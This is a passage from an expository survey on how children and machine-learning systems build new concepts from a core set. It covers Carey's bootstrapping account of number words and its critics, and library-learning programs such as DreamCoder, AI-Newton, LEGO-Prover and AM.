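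The dispute over whether core concepts are innate matters for whether a machine could learn a core set, but much less for whether it could extend one. A two-year-old who can keep track of three objects can build on that ability whether or not she was born with it.

### From reciting to counting

Children learn to recite the number words when they have just turned two, and many can touch the objects in a row one by one as they do so, but they don't yet know what most of the words mean. Carey describes how a "one-knower" hands over one penny when an experimenter asks for one, but grabs a bunch when asked for two, three or five, and the bunch is no bigger for "five" than for "two".

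Children usually learn what "one" means between 24 and 30 months, according to *How to grow a self*. They take another six to nine months to learn "two". Some months later they learn "three", and some learn "four" the same way. Then, at about three and a half, they work out how counting gives the size of a set, and can hand over as many objects as they are asked for, up to the highest number they can count to.

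The difference is clearest when children correct their mistakes. When a child asked for four objects gives the wrong number, the experimenter asks her to count them and fix it. A child who understands counting takes away an object if there are too many and adds one if there are too few. One-, two- and three-knowers almost always add more, even if they have just counted to six.

Even the children who pass this test have more to learn. *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* (Das, Cheyette and colleagues) cites research in which many of them could not say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine. These children pass the sorting test for having a concept of seven, but not yet the inference test. Carey adds that, after they understand counting, children take about six months to learn roughly how large a set each word above "five" goes with. So the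 sudden change at three and a half is real, but children mainly gain a procedure at that point.

### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey thinks children build the concept of a whole number from parts that don't contain it. Her name for this is Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. It has four steps:

1. The child memorises the number words in order. They are placeholders, with no more meaning than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo".
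2. The child gives the first few words partial meanings. She learns "one" much as she learns "a", and "two" much as children learn the special ending for pairs that some languages have. The ability to keep track of up to three objects supports these meanings.
3. The child notices an analogy. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set.
4. The child generalises. If a number word refers to sets of n objects, the next word refers to sets of n + 1.

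On this account, the child learns "two" by matching it to pairs of objects but learns "five" only through its place in the counting list, as one more than four. Neither of the infant systems could represent exactly five, and the list could do so only after the child connected it to sets of objects. This is why Carey says the child ends up with more expressive power than at the start.

Das and colleagues suggest that the change comes after "three" because a three-knower has seen one step along the list match one added object twice. A two-knower has seen this only once, so it looks more like a coincidence.

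### The charge of circularity

The psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield object that the fourth step assumes what Carey wants to explain. A child who considers the rule "the next word means one more" must already be able to think of one more than n, for any n. They also ask why children choose this rule. A child could instead think that numbers start over after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. Everything a three-knower knows fits this system too. They argue that children who avoid it must already have something with the structure of the whole numbers.

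Not all children avoid the mistake of thinking that numbers eventually return to zero. Rips and colleagues mention a child who believed that numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero. When the experimenter suggested a million one hundred, the child said there was no such number but wished there were.

Georges Rey, who argued that people possess all their concepts from birth, makes two similar objections. He says that a child cannot match "next word" to "one more" without already understanding both. He also raises the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, that any set of examples fits many different rules. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until 2100 and blue afterwards". Carey replies that she is explaining how children generalise and need not justify it. That is a fair answer to Goodman, but it leaves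 open the psychological question of why almost all children settle on the same rule.

*Refining the role of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026) defends Carey by arguing that an analogy can suggest an idea before anyone understands it. In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory, people form analogies by matching the relations between things and ignoring what the things themselves are like. An atom is like the solar system because in both, something at the centre attracts what goes around it, even though a nucleus isn't hot like the sun. In one experiment, young children who learned to call objects of three sizes "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby" became better at matching objects by relative size, even when other similarities were misleading. If a label can draw attention to a relation, the count list might do the same.

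A 2024 revision of Carey's theory, "hybrid bootstrapping", draws on the philosopher Nancy Nersessian's work on how scientists form concepts. The learner builds a model that mixes elements from different domains, then repeatedly revises it under each domain's constraints. This makes the third step more specific and explains where a new hypothesis might come from, but it doesn't by itself rule out numbers that start over after ten. The philosopher Markus Pantsar appeals to culture to rule this out, since children grow up among people who use "eleven" for sets of eleven.

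Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children get whole numbers by mapping half-understood symbols onto sets. She proposes instead that language lets them combine what the core systems already represent. The system for objects provides the idea of adding an individual, and the system for approximate number the idea that a set has a size. If she is right, number is a new combination, not a new primitive, so even Fodor could accept that children learn it. The six-month delay before children connect larger number words with approximate sizes counts against this proposal, because the connection should be there from the start.

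### A program that learns to count in stages

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered the charge of circularity with a program that has 15 primitives. Three of them test whether a set has exactly one, two or three objects. Others combine sets, take an object out of a set, express "and", "or", "not" and "if", and move along the memorised list of number words. The last primitive lets a definition refer to itself (recursion).

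A hypothesis in this system is a small program that takes a set and returns a number word. The correct program returns "one" if the set has one object. Otherwise, it removes an object, finds the word for the remaining set, and returns the next number word. Given three cats, it removes two, one at a time, then moves forward two words from "one" to "three".

The data were simulated pairs of sets and words, as if a child heard "two cats" in a room with several animals. The researchers took the frequency of each word from transcripts of English speech to children aged 20 to 40 months, in which small numbers are much more common than large ones. They deliberately paired some of the sets with the wrong word.

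The program is a Bayesian learner. Short hypotheses start with a higher probability, and recursive ones have an extra penalty. With a list of ten words and the researchers' usual error setting, a hypothesis that returns the word used gives that word a probability of 0.775. A hypothesis that returns no word gives it 0.1, and one that returns a different word gives it 0.025. The program therefore does better to leave "five" undefined than to guess.

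With few examples, the best hypothesis defines only "one", because that word is common and its definition is short. More examples justify adding "two" and then "three". Eventually the recursive hypothesis becomes the best because it explains all the words at once, and the program moves from three words to the whole list, as children do.

However, when the change comes depends on the penalty for recursion. In the main run, the penalty made recursive hypotheses about 72 billion times less likely at the start. Without it, the program learned to count soon after learning "one". With a far larger penalty, it spent a long time as a four-knower. Many values in between produce the stages seen in children, but Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't predict exactly when the change will come.

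The program can also represent the number systems that Rips and colleagues worried about. It assigns them low probability because they take longer to define and predict the wrong words for large sets. When the researchers labelled sets of six objects "one" and sets of seven "two", the program learned that numbers start over after five, though they had to adjust its search to find such a complex definition. So it can learn systems other than the ordinary whole numbers. But Piantadosi and colleagues admit that if starting over were itself a primitive, the predictions would change substantially.

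The 2012 model also starts with other abilities and assumptions built in. It already recognises sets of one, two and three, knows the order of the number words, and considers only hypotheses that assign number words to sets. It doesn't have to discover that the list never returns to an earlier word. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, say that researchers typically assume the primitives of such models in advance. The 2012 model shows how a learner could pick out counting from what it can already express, which answers Rips's objection better than Fodor's.

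The model also leaves out Carey's analogy. In it, extra practice with "one", "two" and "three" can't help a three-knower, who can already explain those words, but Das and colleagues cite experiments in which such practice helped children learn to count sooner. In their newer model, the practice helps too, because the match between the list and small sets makes the counting rule easier to find. They say the newer model avoids building in the final concept, and it can invent a new type of number defined by the list. But it searches only 75 possible systems, which include the stages children go through, so a follower of Fodor could still object that its makers supplied the answer.

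### How the order of examples changes what adults learn

Adults can report their hypotheses, which makes it easier to see whether they build new concepts from earlier ones. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023) reports four online experiments with 165, 165, 120 and 120 people. Participants watched a "magic egg" with stripes and spots change the length of a segmented stick by touching it. The true rule was to multiply the number of segments by the number of stripes, then subtract the number of spots. An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

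Everyone saw three examples, wrote down a guess and predicted some new cases, then did the same after three more examples. One group began with the three examples in which only the stripes varied. Another group saw the same two sets of three in the opposite order. At the end, the predictions of the group that began with stripes matched the rule 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the other group and about 6% for random guessing. In the first group, 37.8% of people wrote down the true rule, compared with 6% in the second. All six examples stayed on the screen, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

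The people who started with the harder examples often went wrong early. 89% of them first guessed a complicated rule, such as one about whether there were more stripes than spots. Half of these kept their rule or made it more elaborate after seeing the simple examples. In the group that began with stripes, by contrast, 79% of those who worked out the multiplication in the first half went on to find the whole rule.

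Another set of examples fitted both "multiply, then subtract" and "subtract, then multiply" equally well. Among people who saw the multiplication first, 24.5% wrote the multiply-first rule and only one person wrote the subtract-first rule. Experiments 3 and 4 showed the subtraction first, which reduced the share of people who gave the multiply-first rule from 25.4% to 8.7%, but only five people gave the subtract-first rule. People seem to reuse what they have just learned, but they also prefer to add or subtract last, whatever the order of the examples.

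Zhao and colleagues compared these results with several computer models. The best-fitting models store useful pieces of earlier hypotheses and treat them as single units. A model with fixed primitives did not show the effect of order, because it tended to find the true rule once it had seen all six examples. This is good evidence that people name chunks and build with them, at least in a short task. But the participants were adults who already knew how to multiply, and the experimenters chose examples that made multiplication easy to spot. The results are therefore better evidence about how people extend a set of concepts than about how they acquire the first ones.

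### Language, teachers and people without count words

Grammar affects how early children learn the first number words. Chinese and Japanese don't mark singular and plural as English does, and Carey reports that children who speak them learn what "one" means several months later, although they learn to recite the number list just as early. In Slovenian, which has a special form for pairs, children learn "one" and "two" sooner. But Das and colleagues point out that this head start doesn't carry over to understanding how counting works, so grammar seems to help only with the first number words.

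Teaching the words isn't enough either, since children recite the count list for a year and a half before they understand it. They learn the list from adults, and not every language has one. The Pirahã, an isolated people in the Amazon, have words that mean roughly "one", "two" and "many". Carey cites the psychologist Peter Gordon, who found that they have both of the number systems seen in infants but do not represent large exact numbers. Yet *The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem* (2026) stresses that they can match one set to another, object for object, which a person can do without knowing how many objects there are. These findings suggest that a count list matters a great deal for exact number, though the Pirahã also differ from most people psychologists test in their schooling and their need for large numbers.

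Somebody had to invent the first count lists. Anthropologists have described partial counting systems, which Carey takes as evidence that people developed number concepts over generations and centuries. A child learns the list from other people, so only humanity as a whole extended its number concepts on its own.

Later concepts show the same dependence. Children usually come to understand fractions between the ages of 8 and 12, and at first they treat them as a strange kind of whole number. They add the tops together and the bottoms together, so ½ + ⅓ becomes ⅖, which is less than ½. Das and colleagues report that children can learn faster from lessons that link fractions to physical quantities than from lessons based on memorisation.

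### Which ingredients are necessary?

Children show that a learner can start with a core set of concepts and extend it, but not which of their advantages are necessary. They have bodies, core systems, language and teachers all at once, and it would be unethical to raise a child without one of these as an experiment. The Pirahã, whose language has no count list, provide a partial comparison for the effect of count lists, but for little else.

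Researchers can leave ingredients out of a program to see whether it learns without them. The 2012 model has no body, no sense of approximate number and no analogies, but it still learns to match number words to sets. None of these is necessary for that narrow task, given the model's 15 primitives. They may still be necessary for acquiring the primitives, or for children, who can't search through a million steps as the program could.

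People may need some kinds of help only because of human limits. The order of the examples strongly affected Zhao and colleagues' participants but hardly affected the model with fixed primitives, which could search many more rules. A machine with enough computing power might likewise learn short rules without a helpful teacher. With longer rules it would face the same difficulty as people, because each added symbol multiplies the number of possible rules.

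## Programs that build a library of concepts from a few primitives

A program can start from a written list of primitives, so anyone can see which concepts it added and check whether it used them. Children, by contrast, come to a psychology experiment with two or three years of unrecorded learning. Experiments with such programs are the most direct tests of whether a machine can extend a core set of concepts, although most cover narrow fields such as arithmetic or text editing.

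### Solving, compressing and trying again

Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery*, asked how a learner could make a start in a field it knows almost nothing about. Nearly all its first attempts will fail, and if the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", the failures teach it very little. Their E.C. algorithm (for "exploration" and "compression") repeats two steps:

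1. The program lists the most probable expressions in its current language, up to a fixed number, and tests them on every task.
2. It picks solutions that have many parts in common, names the parts that recur, and makes frequent parts more probable in the next round.

A combination that was long and improbable in one round can therefore be short and probable in the next.

Suppose the tasks are to produce the numbers 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64. The program could write them as 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and so on, or it could build a squaring function and apply it to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The algorithm prefers the set of solutions with fewer distinct parts. In its notation, the first written-out product has 4 distinct parts, and each further product adds 3. The first use of squaring has 7, and each further use adds 2. Both methods need 13 parts for the first four numbers, but for all five, squaring needs 15 and writing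 out the products needs 16.

The main test had 1,000 tasks, one for each polynomial of degree two or less with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 9. To solve a task, an expression had to give the right value for every input from 0 to 9. The program started with 0, 1, addition, multiplication and four combinators, which are operations that only pass inputs to functions. Without learning, the program searched 150,000 expressions and solved 27 tasks. With learning, it searched the same number in 15 rounds of 10,000 and solved nearly all of them. The final library contained functions that add 1 or 2 to a number, and others that multiply x by a function of x. These are useful for building quadratics such as x² + 3x + 3, which the program could write as x × (x + 3) + 3.

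Dechter and colleagues then removed easy tasks to see how much the program depended on them. Removing only the constant functions or only the linear ones made no difference, but removing both sharply reduced performance. Performance dropped again when they kept only quadratics whose coefficients were all above 0. With coefficients all above 1, the program solved nothing, because none of its first 10,000 expressions was a solution, so it had nothing to compress. In the full set, the program had been able to learn useful parts separately by solving the easy tasks.

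In another experiment, the only logical primitive was NAND, an operation on two true-or-false inputs that returns "false" only when both are true. The tasks came from 1,000 random circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The program rebuilt all three gates without being told which ones the researchers had used. It made NOT by giving NAND the same input twice, and made AND by applying NOT to NAND's output.

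The algorithm can also get stuck. When the tasks were 272 truth tables with up to three inputs, most of ten runs stopped improving at around 50%, while a few found much better libraries. Dechter and colleagues blame the method's circularity, since it searches mainly among programs that resemble the solutions it already has. People can get stuck too. Some participants in the magic-egg experiments held on to a complicated first guess, and Zhao, Lucas and Bramley call such cases "learning traps" in *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*.

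### DreamCoder's three phases

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) improved how this method finds shared code and added a neural network to guide the search. Each round of learning has three phases.

In the wake phase, the system tries to write a program for each task, which usually consists of a few example inputs and outputs. From these examples, the neural network estimates which functions the solution is likely to need, and the system tries the most probable programs first. If several programs solve the task, the system keeps up to five, favoring those that are short in its current language.

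The abstraction phase adds functions to the library. Let L be the library, x a task and ρ a program that solves it. The system looks for the L that maximises

P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x|ρ) P(ρ|L),

where the product runs over the tasks it has solved and the maximum over different ways of writing each solution. P(L) is smaller for a longer library, and P(ρ|L) is larger for a program that is short when written with that library. Maximising the product therefore means finding the smallest total length for the library and the solutions together.

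Finding shared concepts is hard because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. In one example, DreamCoder has used only very basic operations to solve two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Both solutions go through the list item by item, but the code for this is mixed up with the code for doubling or subtracting. If DreamCoder rewrites both programs in the right way, each contains *map*, a standard programming function that applies any other function to every item in a list. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings in this case, so DreamCoder stores them in a compressed form that shares their common pieces, which takes minutes to compute. Stitch, a 2023 system by Matthew Bowers and colleagues, instead finds shared fragments by building candidates from the top down.

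The dreaming phase trains the network. DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a neural network well, so it makes up more. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create problems, and searches for the simplest solution to each. The network learns to predict these solutions, along with those found in the wake phase. As the library grows, the random programs become more complex and provide better training data.

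The network also offsets the longer searches that come with a growing library. For example, there are 64,000 ways to make three choices from 40 functions. A network that could narrow each choice to the five most likely functions would leave 125.

### From filter to sorting

DreamCoder's list-processing experiment shows how one learned concept can rest on others. The system started with *map*, a function called *fold* that combines the items of a list one after another, and basic operations for building lists and taking them apart. It trained on 109 tasks, with another 109 for testing, and added about 20 functions. Four of its concepts form a chain:

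- *Filter* keeps the items in a list that pass some test.
- *Maximum* uses *filter*. A program can find the largest number by keeping only the item that has nothing greater in the list.
- *Nth largest* uses both. To get the second largest number in the list 3, 9, 5, a program can filter out the 9 and take the maximum of the rest, which is 5.
- *Sort* takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on, to produce 9, 5, 3.

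DreamCoder found its sorting program after six rounds of learning, in less than ten minutes of search. The program has five function calls, but it would have 32 if written in the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding this longer version by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years. The starting language could already express sorting, so Fodor would not have counted this as a gain in expressive power.

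### How much the library contributed

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in several other fields, with different primitives in each.

| Field | Starting primitives | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | General functions for lists | 128 for training, 108 for testing | Solved 3.7% of test tasks before learning and 79.6% after |
| Drawing | Pen control, loops, arithmetic on angles and distances | 160 pictures, half for testing | Nearly 100% of test tasks |
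| Block towers | Control of a simulated hand, loops | 107 towers, half for testing | Nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Physics formulas | *Map*, *fold* and similar functions, arithmetic | 60 laws and identities | Learned 93% |
| Basic programming | Recursion and a few operations from the 1959 language Lisp | 20 exercises | Solved all 20 |

The library and the network together produced the improvement in text editing from 3.7% to 79.6%. To separate their effects, Ellis and colleagues ran versions without the abstraction phase and versions without the dreaming phase. In drawing and tower building, none of the alternatives solved more than 60% of the test tasks. The complete system also did better than versions that stored whole solutions in the library without looking for shared parts, so storing past solutions was not enough to match it. Across all fields, systems with deeper libraries, in which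 functions rest on several layers of earlier ones, tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). The network led to deeper libraries as well as faster search, so no fixed share of the improvement can be attributed to the library.

In physics, DreamCoder first learned operations on vectors, then a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance. It used that pattern for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force, so one learned concept helped with more than one later task. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because people had already worked out that mass, charge and distance were the quantities to measure. The tasks came from revision sheets for physics exams, and each one gave DreamCoder numerical values for the variables in a known formula.

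DreamCoder's programming exercises come closest to starting from a minimal core set. The program began with recursion and a handful of list operations, built *fold* and then its opposite, *unfold*, and used these two to define other functions, including *map*, which it had been given in other experiments. The 20 exercises, at the level of an introductory course, took about five days on 64 processors, or almost a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning so much from so few primitives is unlikely to be the best route to AI. They would rather start with a richer set of concepts, such as the core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants.

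### A machine that learns arithmetic from a teacher

DreamCoder takes its training tasks in random order and determines without guidance which ones it can already solve. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) describes the Minimalist Machine, a program that starts with much less than DreamCoder and receives much more teaching. Its knowledge base is empty at first, so it has no numbers, no arithmetic and no function for going through a list.

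It does have a fixed form for anything it learns. Its programs are a small part of the logic programming language Prolog, and consist of predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is the next number after". The machine can state a predicate p as a simple fact, using one of four patterns, or as a rule of the form

p(X, Y) if p₀(V₀, V₁) and p₁(V₂, V₃).

Here p₀ and p₁ can be any predicates the machine already knows, and each V is one of the three variables X, Y and Z. For instance, with predicates for *parent* and *male*, it could define *father* by requiring both. The machine may also use p itself on the right-hand side, which makes the rule recursive, so recursion needs no special pattern.

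The lessons follow the order of a primary school course, in 11 steps. The first three teach the machine to pick out parts of a pair, compare them and rearrange them. The next four cover counting, addition and subtraction, and the last four lead to multiplication and division. For each predicate, the teacher supplies correct and incorrect examples. For addition, these might include 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 as correct examples and 1 + 2 = 4 as an incorrect one. The machine tries facts and then rules in a fixed order, and stores the first candidate that agrees with all the examples.

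Addition depends on an earlier predicate called transfer_one, which moves one unit from the second number of a pair to the first. For example, (2, 3) becomes (3, 2), and the total stays the same. The machine defines transfer_one with two predicates about counting. It uses one to replace the first number with the next number, and the other, backwards, to replace the second number with the previous one.

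The machine needs two rules to add. If the second number is zero, the answer is the first number. Otherwise, the machine applies transfer_one and adds the new pair. For 2 + 3, it goes from (2, 3) to (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0), and returns 5. This is like moving pennies one at a time from one pile to another and then counting the second pile.

Multiplication works in a similar way, on containers of equal size. For 3 × 2, the machine starts with three containers of two and a remainder of 0. It opens the containers one by one, which raises the remainder to 2, 4 and then 6, and stops when none are left. Division reverses this by filling containers until the remainder is 0, so the program handles only exact division. Because the programs define relations between numbers, they can also run in reverse. If someone asks which two numbers multiply to six, the machine lists 1 and 6, 2 and 3, 3 and 2,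 and 6 and 1.

The machine found its first recursive rule, the one for addition, after testing 73 candidates. Several later tasks took about 100,000. Magiera and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing library. Each new predicate increases the number of possible rules, because there are 3⁴, or 81, ways to fill the four variable positions and, if the machine knows n predicates, (n + 1)² ways to choose p₀ and p₁. Multiplying the two gives 9,801 possible rules with 10 known predicates and 104,976 with 35. The figure of 73 also depends on luck, because the machine tests candidates in a fixed order and the right rule could have come earlier or later.

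Unlike many neural networks, the machine doesn't lose old concepts when it learns new ones, but it has no way to tidy up its library. Magiera and colleagues also acknowledge that designing the lessons moves much of the hard work from the learner to the teacher. In research on learning in logic, "predicate invention" means that a learner creates new predicates to build with. In the Minimalist Machine, the teacher decided to include a predicate, named it transfer_one and chose examples of it, so the machine only had to find a definition. In Dechter and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the learner created a NOT gate without being asked for one.

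### Defining mass and energy from simulated experiments

Someone still has to decide what to measure, and physics is a good place to test whether a program can help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an early attempt, a system from the 1970s and 1980s called BACON. It searched tables of numbers for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant, and so rediscovered the form of some known laws.

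In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) went further by withholding quantities such as mass, force and energy. Their system received simulated data, with random measurement errors, from 46 experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes, including collisions, pendulums and orbits. It could observe only the positions of the balls and the distances between them, the lengths of the springs, and the time. It could add, subtract, multiply, divide, take powers and calculate rates of change, so it could immediately define velocity as the rate at which position changes.

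Mass is harder because it can't be read from a ball's position. In one experiment, a ball hangs from a fixed spring, and how far the spring stretches depends only on the ball. AI-Newton stored this measurement as a property of the ball. To use a ball's mass in another experiment, it hung that ball from the same spring. It could also define mass by how fast a ball bounces on the end of a spring. Physicists call the first measure gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. AI-Newton found that the two always had the same value and kept only one of them.

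The program built up the concept of energy in stages. In elastic collisions, it found that the total kinetic energy, which depends on the balls' masses and speeds, stays the same. It named this quantity and tried it in other experiments. When a ball moves on a spring, its kinetic energy keeps changing, so the law fails. The program looked for a simple term that would restore the law and found elastic potential energy, the energy stored in the stretched spring. It added terms for gravity near the ground and between planets in the same way, arriving at a law of energy conservation that covers all these cases. It reached Newton's second law by similar steps, though its convention differs from the textbook one by a factor of 2.

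With a limit of 1,200 trials, AI-Newton found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws in an average run. Fang and colleagues report that it made its discoveries in a different order each time, and that it could still find the important laws when they removed some experiments at random. It could not do so without very simple experiments, such as a ball moving in a straight line or a single ball on a spring. Dechter and colleagues' program likewise failed without its easiest tasks.

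Fang and colleagues' description of AI-Newton as having no prior physical knowledge is true only in a narrow sense. They did not give it the concept of mass, but they did give it a template for fixed properties of an object, measured in a particular experiment with a standard object, and mass fits this template exactly. They also supplied the division of the world into balls, springs and planes, and a mathematical operation well suited to deriving forces from energies. The simulated data came from equations that already contained mass and gravity, in experiments with no friction to complicate the results. AI-Newton's definitions were its own in the sense that no one wrote them or asked for them by name, but people had chosen structures and data that suited those definitions.

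King mentions AM and Eurisko, two programs from the 1970s and 1980s that also generated concepts, and says that nobody has yet worked out how a machine can transform its own language and invent concepts that its designers didn't specify. AI-Newton adds words to its language but can't add a new kind of template. Fang and colleagues suggest giving it vectors as a possible next step.

### Do language models reuse what they store?

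Because large language models can already do a great deal of mathematics and programming, several groups have asked them to write general-purpose functions or proofs, store them and use them in later problems. A prominent example is *LEGO-Prover* (2023), by Haiming Wang and colleagues, which is designed to turn an ordinary written proof into a formal one that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, will accept. One part of the system writes the proofs, while another writes and improves lemmas (small results that help to prove larger ones) and adds them to a shared library. Wang and colleagues reported that the system solved 45.5% of a set of competition-style problems, compared with 38.5% for an earlier method without a library, and credited the growing library for the improvement.

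In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked the records of the solved problems to see how the system had used its lemmas. It had learned more than 20,000. Only 1,233 were provided to it when it wrote a successful proof, and just one appeared word for word in two proofs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. They suggest that the system does better mainly because it gets more chances to correct its own mistakes.

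The researchers found the same pattern in TroVE, which writes Python functions to answer mathematics questions. After 3,201 questions, its libraries contained 15 functions, not counting lines that only load standard software. Correct answers reused only two of these functions, one that tests for prime numbers and one that tests for perfect squares, three times in total. Without its library but with the same number of attempts, TroVE did better in three of the four subjects they tested.

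Requiring a lemma to be copied word for word is a strict test of reuse, because a mathematician might adapt an old proof without repeating it. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) therefore measured how much of each lemma would have to change for it to appear in a proof. Proofs were more similar to the lemmas LEGO-Prover had retrieved for them than to other lemmas in its library. But the retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two different proofs. The system seems to have written lemmas that suited one problem but were of little use for other problems.

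In the 2025 study, one attempt by LEGO-Prover took about six times as much computing as one by the earlier method, and about 14 times as much with a model called o3-mini. With the model GPT-4o and an equal number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, and the earlier method solved 23.1%. With equal computing, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%, so nearly all of its advantage came from the extra computing.

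These are careful studies, but they cover only two systems, and the test of separate libraries was small. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The problems may also have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in TroVE's test were too varied, and that standard Python software already covered what they had in common. If so, the learner already had the useful concepts, and a library of new ones couldn't help much.

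The results also depend partly on how each system selects what to store. DreamCoder adds a function only if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions, and a function used in a single task rarely does. LEGO-Prover can add a lemma as soon as it has proved it, even if no later proof will need it.

### What people supplied

The table applies the four questions about learning "on its own" to each system.

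| System | Starting concepts | Tasks and their order | Verifier | Which concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.C. algorithm | People chose combinators and a few operations | People chose the tasks, and the program solved the ones it could | People supplied the right answers | The program chose, by a compression rule that people wrote |
| DreamCoder | People chose primitives for each field | People chose the tasks, and the program took them in random order | People supplied examples or target pictures | The program chose, by a similar rule |
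| Minimalist Machine | None, but people fixed the form of its facts and rules | People chose every predicate and its place in the order | People supplied right and wrong examples | It kept everything that people had taught it |
| AI-Newton | People chose the measurements, operations and templates | People designed the experiments, and the program chose which to study next | The program tested whether a quantity stayed constant or equal to zero | The program chose, by rules that people wrote |
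| LEGO-Prover | A language model brought what it had learned from human writing | People chose the theorems | Isabelle checked the proofs | The model proposed lemmas, and the system stored those it could prove |

People chose the tasks or experiments in every case. DreamCoder generates problems in its dreaming phase, but it uses them only to train its network. New library entries come from solutions to tasks that people set. Ellis and colleagues call having the system set its own problems an important next step, since people often set themselves problems out of curiosity or as practice for something harder. Dechter and colleagues similarly noted in 2013 that people can design their own stepping stones.

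AI-Newton has the most independent verifier, because it doesn't need anyone to tell it the right answer. A quantity that stays constant throughout an experiment, within measurement error, is worth naming. This test works well in mechanics, where conserved quantities are important, but it would not have led DreamCoder to *filter* or the Minimalist Machine to transfer_one. Those concepts were kept because they helped with later tasks, which a program can only find out by trying them.

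## Long-running systems built to grow their own knowledge

The library-learning programs worked on tasks that people had set, and most finished within days. In four other projects, the builders gave a computer a core of knowledge and a way to add to it, and hoped it would keep going with no set end point. The first, in 1976, ran for a few hours at a time, and the longest lasted about forty years.

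### AM and the prime numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program designed to work on whatever scored highest for interest, with no set problems to solve. Douglas Lenat designed it as a doctoral student at Stanford University. It started with 115 concepts from simple set theory, such as *set*, *union* and *equality*, but no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a kind of form with about 25 blanks, mostly empty, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, suggested which blank to fill next, how to fill it and when to create a new concept. The suggestions went onto a list with reasons and a priority score, and AM carried out the one with the highest score.

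AM had to find numbers before it could find primes. Under one of its rules, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker test might be more interesting. AM looked for pairs of equal sets, found very few, and weakened *equality* to "has the same length as". That led to the natural numbers at the 44th task. Multiplication came at the 57th. AM defined it once by replacing every member of one collection with a copy of another and pooling the results, so that collections of three and two give a collection of six. It also reached multiplication in three other ways, and gave it a high score because all four produced the same operation.

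Another rule, to study the inverse of any interesting operation, led AM from multiplication to divisors. A rule about extreme cases then led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with exactly two, such as 13, and 11 numbers with exactly three, such as 49. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM calculated that this was unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then named them primes.

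AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is a basic theorem of arithmetic. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but predicted that this would be "cute but useless" because primes had come from division, so conjectures linking them to addition were less likely to matter. AM could only check examples, since it could not prove anything.

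AM had about 300 concepts when it ran out of time or memory, but its performance had been getting worse as it moved away from set theory. It never mastered remainders or "greater than". It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and stopped working on it. By the 106th task, it was printing a warning that no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat attributed the decline to AM's rules. AM could create new concepts but had great difficulty creating rules suited to them, because a good rule of thumb usually sums up experience, and nobody has that experience yet when a field is new.

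Lenat says that AM made its discoveries without anyone steering it, but he admits that a person had to develop the best of them. For example, AM identified numbers with unusually many divisors as worth studying, and Lenat worked out the mathematics by hand. AM also defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way, but then stopped exploring them. When a user had it continue in a second run, it found that every odd one is a prime plus two.

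### Why AM worked at all

By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation. *EURISKO* describes how AM stored each definition as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing and combining these programs. For instance, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that everything in it is a set. Changing "set" to "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which also makes sense. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often produced a meaningful mathematical idea. As AM built on its own concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit rarely produced anything useful.

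AM's success rate could fall steeply as its definitions get longer. Suppose AM can replace any symbol in a definition with one of ten others. A definition of three symbols then has 30 possible edits, and if six of them make sense, one try in five succeeds. A definition of 60 symbols has 600 possible edits, and if six still make sense, one try in a hundred succeeds. DreamCoder avoids some of this decline by rewriting its solutions with its newest functions, which keeps the solutions short.

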